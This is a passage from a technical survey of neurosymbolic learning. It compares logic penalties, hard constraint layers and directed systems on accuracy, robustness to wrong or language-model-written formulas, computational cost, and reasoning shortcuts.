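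These tasks suit the directed version particularly well because the digits and the rules completely determine the answer. The researchers also gave the penalty the same weight as the ordinary loss instead of tuning it, and they present the experiments mainly as a demonstration of their software. The penalties still raised the plain network's accuracy on two-digit numbers from 79.4% to between 83.1% and 88.4%.

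### Where penalties have more to offer

Many useful formulas only narrow down the answer. "A cat is an animal" rules out some combinations of labels, but it doesn't distinguish a cat from a dog, so a directed system can't compute the label from it. The network still has to learn most of the task, and a penalty for violating the formula can make that easier, especially when there are few labelled examples or when many outputs have to be consistent with each other.

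Xu and colleagues showed this for unlabelled images with their semantic loss. Besides the large gains on handwritten digits and clothing described earlier, the loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 77.1% to 81.8% when 4,000 images had labels. This result came from a single run, and the gain disappeared when all images had labels. The ladder network, which also learns from unlabelled images but uses no logic, was slightly better than the semantic loss on digits with 100 labels (98.9% against 98.4%) and worse on clothing (81.5% against 86.7%). Another method without logic soon beat the semantic loss on CIFAR-10 by about five percentage points.

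The case for logic is stronger when the formula requires more than "exactly one class". Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, trained a network to find people, places and other entities in text and to name the relations between them. Their formulas list the types of entity that each relation allows. For instance, "lives in" might need a person and a place. This excludes many wrong answers in unlabelled text, although it doesn't determine who lives where.

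They also added a second term to the loss, because the semantic loss can be zero while the network is still undecided. For the formula "flu or cold", a network might be certain that a patient has flu and give a cold a probability of 0.5. The formula then holds with certainty, but the network hasn't decided whether the patient also has a cold. The new term measures the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, among the valid outputs. In this example it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and it falls to 0 as the probability of a cold approaches 0 or 1. An ordinary entropy penalty, by contrast, could make the network confident in an invalid output.

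The table shows the percentage of examples in ACE05, a collection of texts such as news, for which the network got both the entities and the relation right:

| Labelled examples per relation | Labels only | Self-training with the formulas | Semantic loss | Semantic loss and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 22.2 | 26.4 |
| 25 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 30.8 | 35.9 |
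| 75 | 33.0 | 37.2 | 38.5 | 41.3 |

In self-training, a program uses the network's predictions to fill in the most likely valid labels for the unlabelled texts, then trains the network on them. Self-training and the semantic loss use the same formulas and texts, so the semantic loss's lead comes from how it uses them. That lead shrinks as the number of labels increases. On SciERC, a collection of scientific abstracts, the network trained with 75 labels per relation scored 12.5% without the penalties and 25.1% with both.

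For structured outputs, penalties improve validity more than accuracy. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the grid-path experiment of Xu and colleagues, the entropy term raised the share of valid paths from 69.9% to 91.6%, but raised the share of correct paths only from 28.5% to 30.1%. Accuracy improved more on Warcraft, where a network must find the path with the lowest total weight across a picture of a game map. The network found that path for 44.8% of maps when trained on labels alone, 50.9% with the semantic loss, and 55.0% with both terms.

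A more recent comparison comes from Auto-NeSy-Bench, a benchmark with 18 tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues published in October 2026. Its main purpose is to test formulas written by language models, but the researchers also trained networks with formulas from human experts. They used each formula in two ways, as a semantic loss and as a semantic probabilistic layer, the hard constraint layer described earlier. In these tasks, the network learns from labels for all the variables in the formula. The table gives F1 scores, with the share of outputs that satisfy the formula in brackets:

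| Task | Plain network | With penalty | With hard layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 0.16 (6%) | 0.18 (88%) | 0.29 (100%) |
| Warcraft paths | 0.78 (86%) | 0.77 (91%) | 0.87 (100%) |
| Sudoku | 0.74 (11%) | 0.85 (23%) | 0.79 (100%) |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.52 (63%) | 0.53 (70%) | 0.35 (100%) |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 0.71 (74%) | 0.72 (83%) | 0.73 (100%) |

On average, the three versions are almost equally accurate, in sharp contrast to the DeepLog results. Here every variable has a label, so the network doesn't have to discover the intermediate steps by itself, and the formula adds less. Results still differ widely between tasks. The layer helped a lot with rankings and paths but did badly on CIFAR-100, perhaps because it has to choose a valid combination of classes even when it is unsure, whereas a plain network can leave every class below the threshold. The Sudoku scores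 vary so much between runs that their order means little. The penalty's weight was also left at 1 on every task, with layer sizes tuned for the hard layer, so a tuned penalty might do somewhat better.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) uses a fuzzy penalty to make specific labels such as "maple" agree with general ones such as "tree". Accuracy on the specific labels stayed at about 86% on CIFAR-100 and rose from 79.0% to as much as 85.1% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. The gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the model also replaces the usual softmax with a layer that can support several classes at once.

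### When a language model writes the formula

So far the formulas have been correct, but in practice somebody has to translate a description in ordinary language into logic and can make mistakes. For each task in Auto-NeSy-Bench, a language model receives such a description and the name and meaning of every variable, then writes the constraint in one of five formats, three of which are Python libraries. A program converts the constraint into clauses and returns any syntax errors to the model for correction.

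The benchmark scores a formula by comparing the worlds it permits with those permitted by the expert's formula. The earlier traffic rule, "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward", permits seven of the eight combinations of the three labels. If a language model leaves out the condition about the road, its formula permits six of those seven. Its precision is then 1, because everything it permits is valid, and its recall is 6/7, or about 0.86, because it excludes one valid combination. The F1 score is 0.92.

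Bortolotti and colleagues tested eleven open-weight language models with 8 to 117 billion parameters. With detailed descriptions, gpt-oss-120b did best, with an average F1 of 0.79, and gemma3-27b did worst, with 0.04. Across all models, detailed descriptions raised the average F1 from 0.33 to 0.46. The average also differed by format, with 0.58 for CPMpy, one of the Python libraries, and 0.36 for DIMACS, the standard text format for logic solvers. The tests did not include the strongest commercial models, so these scores are not an upper limit for language models.

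The researchers then tested the hard layer with formulas that three language models had written in CPMpy from detailed descriptions. All 18 formulas from gpt-oss-120b worked, compared with 12 from olmo3-32b-think and 11 from qwen3-8b. The others were missing, contradictory or incomplete, or caused the program to fail. Of the 41 that worked, 37 permitted exactly the same outputs as the expert's formula. Average F1 was less than 0.03 lower with the models' formulas than with the experts' formulas.

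Even exact matches changed the layer's F1 by up to 0.09 on some tasks, which can't be due to wrong knowledge. This may be because equivalent formulas can compile into different circuits, and the network has to supply the circuit's parameters. Small F1 differences between formulas are therefore hard to interpret.

As a penalty, the correct formulas from language models made outputs more consistent on almost every task with room for improvement. Their average effect on F1, compared with the plain network, was between 0 and +0.02. The exception among the wrong formulas was one by qwen3-8b for a puzzle about shapes and colours, which permitted only 2% of the valid outputs:

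| Version | F1 | Outputs that satisfy the expert's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.79 | 66% |
| Penalty, expert's formula | 0.80 | 70% |
| Penalty, over-strict formula | 0.74 | 43% |
| Hard layer, expert's formula | 0.81 | 100% |
| Hard layer, over-strict formula | 0.70 | 100% |

The over-strict formula lowered F1 by 0.11 when the layer enforced it and by 0.06 when it was used as a penalty. The plain network would have been a better choice than either. The layer's outputs still always satisfied the expert's formula, because the stricter formula permits only outputs that the expert's formula also permits. An engineer who checked only whether outputs obey the rules would not notice the drop in F1.

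Formulas that permit too much did far less harm. For CIFAR-10, two language models given less detailed descriptions wrote formulas that permitted about 19 times as many outputs as the expert's. The layer's F1 fell by 0.06 to 0.07, no more than with exactly correct formulas on the same task. The training labels contain none of the extra outputs, so the network can learn to give them low probabilities.

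With less detailed descriptions, only about half of the usable formulas were correct, and the layer's average F1 was 0.12 to 0.15 lower than with the experts' formulas. The number of outputs a formula excludes is a poor guide to how much it lowers F1. On one task, a formula that permitted 94% of the valid outputs lowered F1 by 0.27, probably because the few it excluded are common in the data.

### Why an over-strict formula does more harm in a hard layer

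Suppose the light is green, a pedestrian is crossing, and the correct label is "stop". The formula is the faulty one, "if the light is green, the car moves forward". Let f be the network's probability for "forward", and assume the network is certain that the light is green.

A hard layer gives "stop" a probability of 0 here, whatever the value of f, and training cannot change this.

With a penalty of weight w, the total loss for this image is

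−ln(1 − f) − w ln f.

The label pulls f towards 0 and the formula pulls it towards 1. The loss is lowest at f = w/(1 + w). If w is 0.1, the network learns a probability of 0.09 for "forward", and the car stops. If w is 1, as in the experiments above, the probability is 0.5, which favours neither action. If w is above 1, the car drives on. The weight therefore determines how far the label can override the formula. Extra labelled images of the same kind don't change this balance if each one also adds a penalty. On unlabelled images only the formula applies, and it pulls f towards 1.

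d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, make the general argument that expert knowledge is often partial or wrong, so a method for adding it to a network has to allow for revision. They point out that knowledge in the loss can reach a reasonable compromise with conflicting data. When an engineer sets a network's weights from rules at the start, as in KBANN, training can correct the rules but may also erase good ones. They don't test these claims, but the example above shows how such a compromise works and how much it depends on w.

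A wrong rule in a directed system can also worsen the networks' predictions for the atoms it uses. Suppose an engineer writes alarm ← burglary but forgets alarm ← earthquake, and an earthquake sets off the alarm in an empty house. One network gives burglary a probability of 0.05, and another gives earthquake 0.9. With both rules, the alarm has probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.905, and the derivative of the loss with respect to burglary is −0.1/0.905 = −0.11. With only the first rule, the alarm has probability 0.05 and the derivative is −1/0.05 = −20. Training on the label "the alarm sounded" then raises the burglary estimate with a gradient about 180 times as large, although the video shows no burglar.

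Directed systems can reduce this problem by allowing for the possibility that the rules may be wrong. An extra rule such as "the alarm sometimes sounds for another reason", with a probability learned from data, provides another explanation for the label. DeepProbLog's rule for random labels works this way. Among undirected systems, Relational Neural Machines and Concordia can lower the weight of a formula that doesn't fit the data.

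### Changing the rules after training

A rule can also be correct during training and out of date afterwards. A directed system has a clear advantage here, because its network only estimates the atoms and an engineer can replace the program that uses them. In the earlier example of digit addition, the network gave image 1 a probability of 0.8 of being a 0, and image 2 a probability of 0.3. A new program can use these estimates to compute the probability that the product of the two digits is 0, which is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. The network needs no new training, although it was trained only on sums.

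In one test, Manhaeve and colleagues reused DeepProbLog's single-digit classifier to add longer numbers, a modest change because the operation was still addition.

Misino, Marra and Sansone (2022) changed the operation itself in *VAEL*, a directed system that can also generate images. One network turns a picture of two handwritten digits into probabilities for each digit and a separate description of details such as handwriting style. A ProbLog program computes the sum from the digits, and another network draws a picture from the digits and the style. The training pictures are labelled only with their sums. VAEL predicted 84.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 52.8% for CCVAE, a similar model without logic.

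The researchers then replaced the addition program with programs for multiplication, subtraction and powers, without retraining. If a user asks for a picture whose digits have the product 12, the program picks a pair such as 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, and the second network draws it. This works because that network receives only the digits and the style, not the operation that selected them. The same approach worked in a small game world, where VAEL learned from single moves and then drew whole paths to a goal using a new planning program. But for these new tasks the paper shows only sample pictures, so it isn't clear how often VAEL gets them wrong.

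Neither experiment includes a network trained with a penalty. Such a network would continue to add until someone retrained it, because it uses the formula only during training. A hard constraint layer could apply a new formula immediately.

Whether the new predictions are accurate depends on what the network learned under the old rules. Marra and colleagues call for more research on how the benefits of written knowledge depend on whether it is still valid in a new setting. The atoms must also remain valid. The 2025 paper *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* describes a network, trained with a Scallop program, that misjudged the size of an object in a picture. The answer was still correct because the program ignored that object. A new program that used the object's size would get the wrong value.

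## What does each approach cost to train and run?

The directed systems that did best on digit addition and Sudoku also need the most computation at prediction time, because they run the logic again for every input. A network trained with a penalty runs as fast as the same network trained without one, but training it can take a lot of computation.

### Where the time goes

A system that grounds its formulas starts by replacing their variables with every combination of objects in the domain. A formula with v variables has nᵛ ground instances in a domain of n objects, so "friends of friends are friends", which has three variables, has a billion instances for 1,000 people. Backward chaining avoids most of this work, but one query can still have many proofs. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) counts six ways for two digits to add up to 13, and 64 ways for two two-digit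 numbers to add up to 135. Adding another digit to each number multiplies the count by about ten.

A probabilistic system then usually compiles the proofs or the formula into a circuit. It does this only once, but the compilation time and the circuit's size can both grow exponentially. Each training step runs through the circuit forward to compute the probability and backward to compute the gradients, and each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

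| | First step | Compilation | Each training step | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Proof search | Yes | Network and circuit | Network and circuit |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | Grounding | Yes | Network and circuit | Network and circuit |
| Semantic loss | Grounding | Yes | Network and circuit | Network only |
| Fuzzy penalty | Grounding | No | Network and formula | Network only |

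Like DeepProbLog, the semantic loss needs a compiled circuit, but only for training. A fuzzy penalty needs no compilation, because it evaluates the formula as written. The evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the ground formula, which can still be very large.

### Why the counting is hard

If a formula has n atoms, each independently true with probability ½, every possible world has probability 1/2ⁿ, and the weighted model count is the number of models divided by 2ⁿ. Computing it therefore also determines whether the formula has any models. That simpler problem, satisfiability (SAT), is already NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly for every formula. An estimate that is always within 10% of the true value would also solve SAT, because it is zero exactly when the formula has no models.

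Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that the gradients needed for training are no easier to compute than the weighted model count. The derivative with respect to an atom is the count with the atom true minus the count with it false. In the alarm example, where an earthquake has probability 0.3, the alarm has probability 1 if there is a burglary and 0.3 if there isn't, so the derivative for burglary is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Conversely, a program that computes derivatives can also compute counts, because if we join a new atom t to a formula with "and", the derivative with respect to t is the original formula's count. Computing exact gradients is therefore #P-complete, and approximating them with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard.

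A simple way to approximate the count is to draw random worlds from the network's outputs and check how many satisfy the formula. The number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the weighted model count. If a formula with 30 atoms has a single model and every atom has probability ½, a sampler needs about a billion draws to find that model once.

Sampling gets easier as the network becomes more confident. When Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit addition, the sampled gradients were useless at first and became a good approximation after about 700 training steps. But they had used exact inference to train the network up to that point, and with sampled gradients alone, it might never have got there. They also prove that, in the worst case, sampling works only once the network gets nearly all atoms right.

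Faster approximations without guarantees were also unreliable. The researchers used gradient descent to make each of 33 formulas from model-counting competitions as probable as possible. All the formulas had fewer than 1,000 atoms and were easy for exact solvers, but none of the fast methods they tried succeeded consistently. Their own estimator, WeightME, draws only worlds that satisfy the formula. On larger sets of competition formulas, its gradients before any training had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.82 with the exact ones (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product t-norm. However, WeightME finds these worlds with a SAT solver, which can also take exponential time. It is therefore hard to improve on exact circuits when compilation is feasible.

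### What DeepLog measured

Derkinderen and colleagues timed predictions for digit addition in DeepLog, with the logic in the architecture. The table gives milliseconds per batch of examples:

| Digits per number | Probabilistic logic | Product t-norm | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.15 | 13.49 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 5.21 | 13.72 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 5.40 | 14.23 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 15.83 | 0.43 |

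Probabilistic logic makes predictions about 14 times slower than the plain network. A network trained with a penalty would take as long as the plain network. But the plain network got no four-digit or ten-digit sums right, so its speed is of little use for them.

In digit addition, the product t-norm is slower than probabilistic logic, although fuzzy logic usually needs less computation. The proofs are mutually exclusive, so the probabilistic version needs no compilation and both circuits have the same size. At each "or", probabilistic logic computes a + b, while the product t-norm computes a + b − a·b.

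Training on 4×4 Sudoku took 54 seconds with probabilistic logic in the architecture, 6 seconds with it in the loss, and 2 seconds without logic. Each network trained until it stopped improving, so the times partly reflect how long that took. The network with logic in the loss never learned the task.

Software quality matters even more. For two-digit addition, the original DeepProbLog takes 0.0352 seconds per query on an ordinary processor (CPU). DeepLog takes 0.000041 seconds on a CPU and about 0.0000015 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), making the GPU version about 23,000 times faster than DeepProbLog. However, the GPU time is an average over a batch of 1,024 queries, which together take about 1.6 milliseconds, while DeepProbLog handles one query at a time. A user with a single query would therefore see a much smaller gain. These times exclude compilation.

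Even with better software, the time per query grows with the number of digits. DeepLog's GPU time per query rises to 0.00015 seconds for three-digit numbers and 0.054 seconds for four-digit numbers. With four digits, DeepLog is slower than the original DeepProbLog with two digits.

### Adding with a carry

The times in the table hardly rise with the number of digits because those programs use a carry-based encoding. The original program instead turns each row of images into a whole number and adds the two. Two-digit numbers have 199 possible sums, from 0 to 198, and each is a separate atom to prove.

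The carry-based program adds column by column, like the DeepProofLog program described earlier, and computes the probabilities of each digit of the sum separately. For two-digit numbers it needs only 22 atoms, ten for each of the last two digits of the sum and two for the leading digit, which is 0 or 1. The circuit is smaller too, because each column depends on the columns to its right only through the carry. Two ten-digit numbers have 10²⁰ possible combinations of digits, but each column has only 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so the ten columns have at most 2,000 combinations in total.

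This works because one yes-or-no value summarises everything to the right of a column. Sudoku has no summary that small, since checking a new row requires knowing which digits already appear in every column and box. Derkinderen and colleagues point out that such a reduction isn't possible in general and treat the two encodings as different tasks.

### Running circuits and rules on GPUs

GPUs are fast when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Compiled circuits are a poor fit because their connections are irregular, so most systems evaluate them one node at a time. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLay*, rearrange a circuit into layers so that a GPU can compute each layer in one go. The earlier circuit for Mary's call shows how this works. It starts with the probabilities 0.5 that Mary hears the alarm, 0.1 for burglary, 0.9 for no burglary and 0.2 for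 earthquake:

| Layer | Operation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18; pass on 0.1 and 0.5 |
| 2 | Add | 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28; pass on 0.5 |
| 3 | Multiply | 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 |

KLay adds extra nodes that pass values on, so that every node takes its inputs from the layer directly below. For each layer, it stores a list of which values to fetch and a list of which ones to combine. Standard machine-learning libraries already have fast operations for both steps. KLay also merges identical parts of circuits, so different queries can share computation.

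One forward and backward pass through a circuit of about 1.1 million nodes for finding paths in Warcraft maps took 11,485 milliseconds with node-by-node evaluation on a CPU and 1.59 milliseconds with KLay on a GPU. The neural network itself took longer, at 2.80 milliseconds. In DeepProbLog, one pass through the training data for two-digit addition fell from 323 seconds to 1.25 seconds.

KLay computes the same probabilities as before, so it loses no accuracy. But it still needs a compiled circuit, and it can't prevent that circuit from growing. With the original encoding, the circuit for digit addition has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three.

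*Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the derivation of facts by running Scallop's forward-chaining programs on a GPU. Users do not have to change their programs. Lobster stores each relation as a table, with an extra column for tags that record how each fact was derived. To apply the rule path(X, Y) ← path(X, Z) ∧ edge(Z, Y), it matches the table of known paths against the table of edges, processing many rows in parallel. In later rounds, it applies the rule only to newly found paths.

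Lobster was on average 5.3 times faster than Scallop across eight applications. In training, the speedup ranged from 1.2 to 16 times, depending on how much of the time was spent on the neural network, which already ran on a GPU. For example, training a system to decide whether a dashed line connects two dots in an image took 32 hours with Lobster and 41 with Scallop.

The drawback is that Lobster can keep only the most probable derivation of each fact, so it makes the same errors as Scallop at k = 1. Each derivation can also use only a limited number of input facts, because the GPU program requires the memory for each tag to be fixed in advance. Biberstein and colleagues set this limit to 300, which was enough for all their tests.

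Engineers can also build hardware for this kind of reasoning, as in the REASON project (2026). Maene and colleagues see two drawbacks to special hardware in general. Users have to buy it, and if the neural network runs on a different device, moving its outputs to the circuit can take more time than the faster circuit saves.

### Learning to approximate the count

A-NeSI avoids compilation by training a second neural network to estimate the weighted model count. For digit addition, it generates its own training data:

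1. Draw random probabilities for the digits in each image.
2. Draw one digit per image from these probabilities.
3. Add the digits with an ordinary program.
4. Train the second network to predict this sum from the probabilities in step 1.

For the two images in the earlier DeepProbLog example, digits drawn this way add up to 1 in 51% of cases, so the second network should learn to output 0.51, the same value DeepProbLog computes. The digit classifier then receives its gradients through this network instead of through a circuit. At prediction time, a user can take the second network's answer or run the addition program on the most probable digits.

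Van Krieken and colleagues used A-NeSI to add 15-digit numbers, for which exact inference without a carry would have to consider about 10¹⁵ options per query. Its accuracy remained similar to that of exact inference, but its gradients are approximate. Any error in the second network biases the digit classifier's training, and the method does not limit the size of that error. A designer also has to choose the distribution for step 1, which *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) describes as a significant limitation.

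### Searching only as far as necessary

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by computing a probability without first listing all proofs. Its algorithm assigns values to atoms one at a time. After each assignment, a procedure called an oracle checks whether the values assigned so far already determine the answer.

For the alarm, suppose the search starts with burglary. If there is a burglary, the alarm sounds regardless of earthquakes, so the algorithm adds 0.6 and stops searching this branch. If there is no burglary, the oracle can't yet determine whether the alarm sounds, so the algorithm tries both values for earthquake. An earthquake adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and no earthquake adds nothing. The total is 0.72, as before.

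The search can also stop early and still give reliable bounds. After the burglary branch, the alarm's probability must be between 0.6 and 1, because the remaining 0.4 is undecided. The midpoint, 0.8, is therefore wrong by at most 0.2. A user can stop the search once the maximum error is small enough or after a fixed time. Scallop's k best derivations and A-NeSI provide no such bounds.

Valentin and colleagues compared these methods on digit addition, with computation times per training example:

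| Method | Accuracy, 4 digits | Seconds | Accuracy, 8 digits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 83.2% | 6.13 | timed out | – |
| DPNL, with a time limit | 82.7% | 0.27 | 72.3% | 1.94 |
| A-NeSI, without explanations | 59.3% | 0.02 | 70.2% | 0.01 |
| DeepProbLog | timed out | – | timed out | – |

The time limit made DPNL about 23 times faster on four-digit numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. A-NeSI was much faster still. Its accuracy on four-digit numbers was low mostly because it was trained only briefly, since its developers reported 92.6% after 100 passes through the data. All methods trained for longer on eight-digit numbers. DPNL and A-NeSI were about equally accurate on these, although DPNL's results had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The comparison did not include KLay or DeepLog.

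Exact DPNL loses no accuracy, but it can take exponential time if the oracle rarely decides early. With a time limit, its guarantee applies to the probability but not to the gradient used in training. Too short a limit can prevent the network from learning. On 4×4 Sudoku, the network reached 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing, with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, and 88% with 0.08 seconds.

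## Does the network learn what the symbols are meant to mean?

Most of the accuracy figures so far measure conclusions, such as sums and Sudoku grids, not the atoms behind them. A network can get every conclusion right while giving the atoms unintended meanings. This is called a reasoning shortcut, and it happened when DeepProbLog's digit classifier called every image a 0.

### A swap that fits every label

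Suppose each example consists of two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them shows a 1. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right:

| Images | Correct label | Network's reading | Label computed from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

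More examples of the same kind can't correct the swap, because the table already covers every possible pair.

Whether the atoms have their intended meanings matters when people reuse them or rely on them as an explanation, but not when they only want the label. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car for both, but its explanation for stopping at a pedestrian is a red light that isn't there. If an engineer then puts the network in an ambulance, with a new program that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

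Sudoku has the same ambiguity. Swapping all the 1s and 3s in a grid doesn't change whether it is valid. There are 4! = 24 ways to label the digits in a 4×4 puzzle, and only one is intended. DeepLog's almost perfect score at judging grids therefore shows that its network can tell the digits apart, but not that it labels each one correctly.

### Counting the mappings that fit

Shortcuts can be counted before any training. Let g be a combination of true values for the atoms, such as "the images show 0 and 1", and let β be the program that computes the label. A mapping α gives the combination that the network reports for each g. It fits if

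β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

One of the fitting mappings is the intended one, and all the others are shortcuts.

In the example with two images, a network that processes both images together can output any of four combinations for each of the four inputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. A mapping fits the labels if it sends (0, 0) and (1, 1) each to either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and sends (0, 1) and (1, 0) each to either (0, 1) or (1, 0). This leaves 2⁴ = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the same classifier reads each image separately, it can only keep the digits, swap them, call everything 0, or call everything 1. The last two always produce the label 0, so only the intended mapping and the swap fit.

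The number of shortcuts grows quickly when many combinations have the same label. If M combinations share a label, they multiply the number of shortcuts by Mᴹ. In digit addition, ten pairs have the sum 9, so a network that processes both images together can rearrange or merge these pairs in 10¹⁰ ways without changing the sum.

The training data matter too. Suppose a classifier reads each digit separately and its only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as its readings of the 4 and the 5 add up to 9. It can likewise read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, as long as its readings of the 3 and the 2 add up to 5. Sixty mappings therefore fit the examples. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the intended mapping, because the first fixes the reading of the 5 and the other examples then fix the rest.

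Full digit addition has no shortcuts for such a classifier. More generally, Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that a task has no shortcuts for it if no two digits give the same label when each is paired with itself. If the classifier read every 3 as a 7, it would give two 3s the sum 14, which doesn't match their label, 6. The condition fails for "exactly one", because two 0s and two 1s have the same label.

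For larger problems, Marconato and colleagues recommend the program countrss. It represents the mapping as a table with a true-or-false entry for each pair of actual and reported values, and writes the requirement that the labels match as a formula. Each assignment of entries that satisfies the formula is a mapping that meets the requirement, so the program can estimate the number of such mappings with an approximate model counter.

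### Do rules and constraints produce different shortcuts?

In theory, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same basic shortcuts. When the network is certain about every atom, all three follow ordinary logic in determining which labels are correct. Marconato and colleagues conclude that a mapping without uncertainty is a shortcut either for all three or for none.

The methods can differ when the network is uncertain. Suppose it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a value of 0.5 each, and the label is "stop". Under Łukasiewicz logic, "red light or pedestrian" is completely true, so training doesn't push the network towards either one. If the values are treated as independent probabilities, the statement has a probability of only 0.75, so training continues to change the outputs. For DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, every uncertain shortcut is a mixture of deterministic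 mappings that fit the labels, so if only the intended mapping fits, there are no shortcuts.

Takemura and Inoue measured what several systems learn in practice. In one experiment, they removed the labels of all 6s and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never reading a rotated image as a 9. This is the same problem as making the condition of an implication false. The table shows how each system handled images of 6s:

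| System | Reading of the logic | Rotated 6s not read as 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Directed | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | Directed | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Semantic loss | Undirected | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Undirected | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix system | Directed and undirected | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The two directed systems are at opposite ends of the results, so the results don't divide by direction. DeepProbLog's failure resembles that of the semantic loss, which makes sense because querying whether a constraint holds leads to nearly the same loss. When the researchers hid the 9s instead, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of them and the matrix system 65.6%, while the other three recognised none.

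Their second experiment used only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three mappings fit. All of them read 0 and 1 correctly, but two get 2, 3 and 4 wrong, for example by reading them as 3, 2 and 3. The researchers then added 0 + 2 = 2, and later also 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly:

| System | Four sums | Five sums | Seven sums |
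|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 21.1 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix system | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

The low scores don't support Takemura and Inoue's interpretation that the systems are stuck in shortcuts. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images, so a real shortcut would score 41.1%. A score of 19.1% matches the share of zeros alone, so those networks probably read every image as a 0, which doesn't fit the sums. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far worse than guessing and hard to reconcile with its good results on ordinary digit addition, so the set-up may be the cause. The fifth sum also removes all ambiguity by fixing the 2, which then fixes the 3 and the 4, so from that point on the table measures how well each system trains rather than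 how well it avoids shortcuts.

The matrix system may also have had extra help. In the paper's worked example, the rule for the sum 5 comes close to labelling the digits, because it requires the images to show a 2 and a 3, although 1 and 4 also add up to 5. Neither experiment shows a consistent advantage for directed or undirected systems.

### Why independent outputs can't express some doubts

When the labels and the logic are consistent with two readings of the symbols, a network should ideally divide its probability between them. Many systems can't do this because they treat the atoms as independent, as the alarm calculations did.

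Suppose glare hides the colour of a traffic light, so it could equally well be red or green. The knowledge includes the constraint "not both red and green". The sensible belief and the closest independent one look like this:

| Combination | Sensible belief | Independent outputs of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Green only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

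The independent outputs put probability 0.25 on the forbidden pair. This probability is the product of the two outputs, so to make it zero the network has to rule out either red or green, although the image supports neither choice. The network therefore can't represent that the answer is one or the other while remaining unsure which.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, studied what this means for shortcuts. They call a system shortcut-aware if it can spread its probability over the mappings that fit. For images of a 1 and a 0 with the label "exactly one", an aware system would give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. Independent outputs of 0.5 would give the label itself a probability of only 0.5, so a network that fits the labels has to commit to one reading. In 20 training runs, all 20 networks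 learned to predict the labels, and 11 of them learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

The researchers also proved that independent outputs usually can't represent uncertainty between shortcuts. They can do so only if some atoms are fixed and the others can take every combination of values. This condition holds, for instance, if the label depends only on the first atom, so the second can take any value. It fails for "exactly one", where both digits are uncertain but only two of the four combinations are allowed. A ProbLog programmer can get around the limit by adding hidden atoms that link the others, but benchmark programs usually don't include them.

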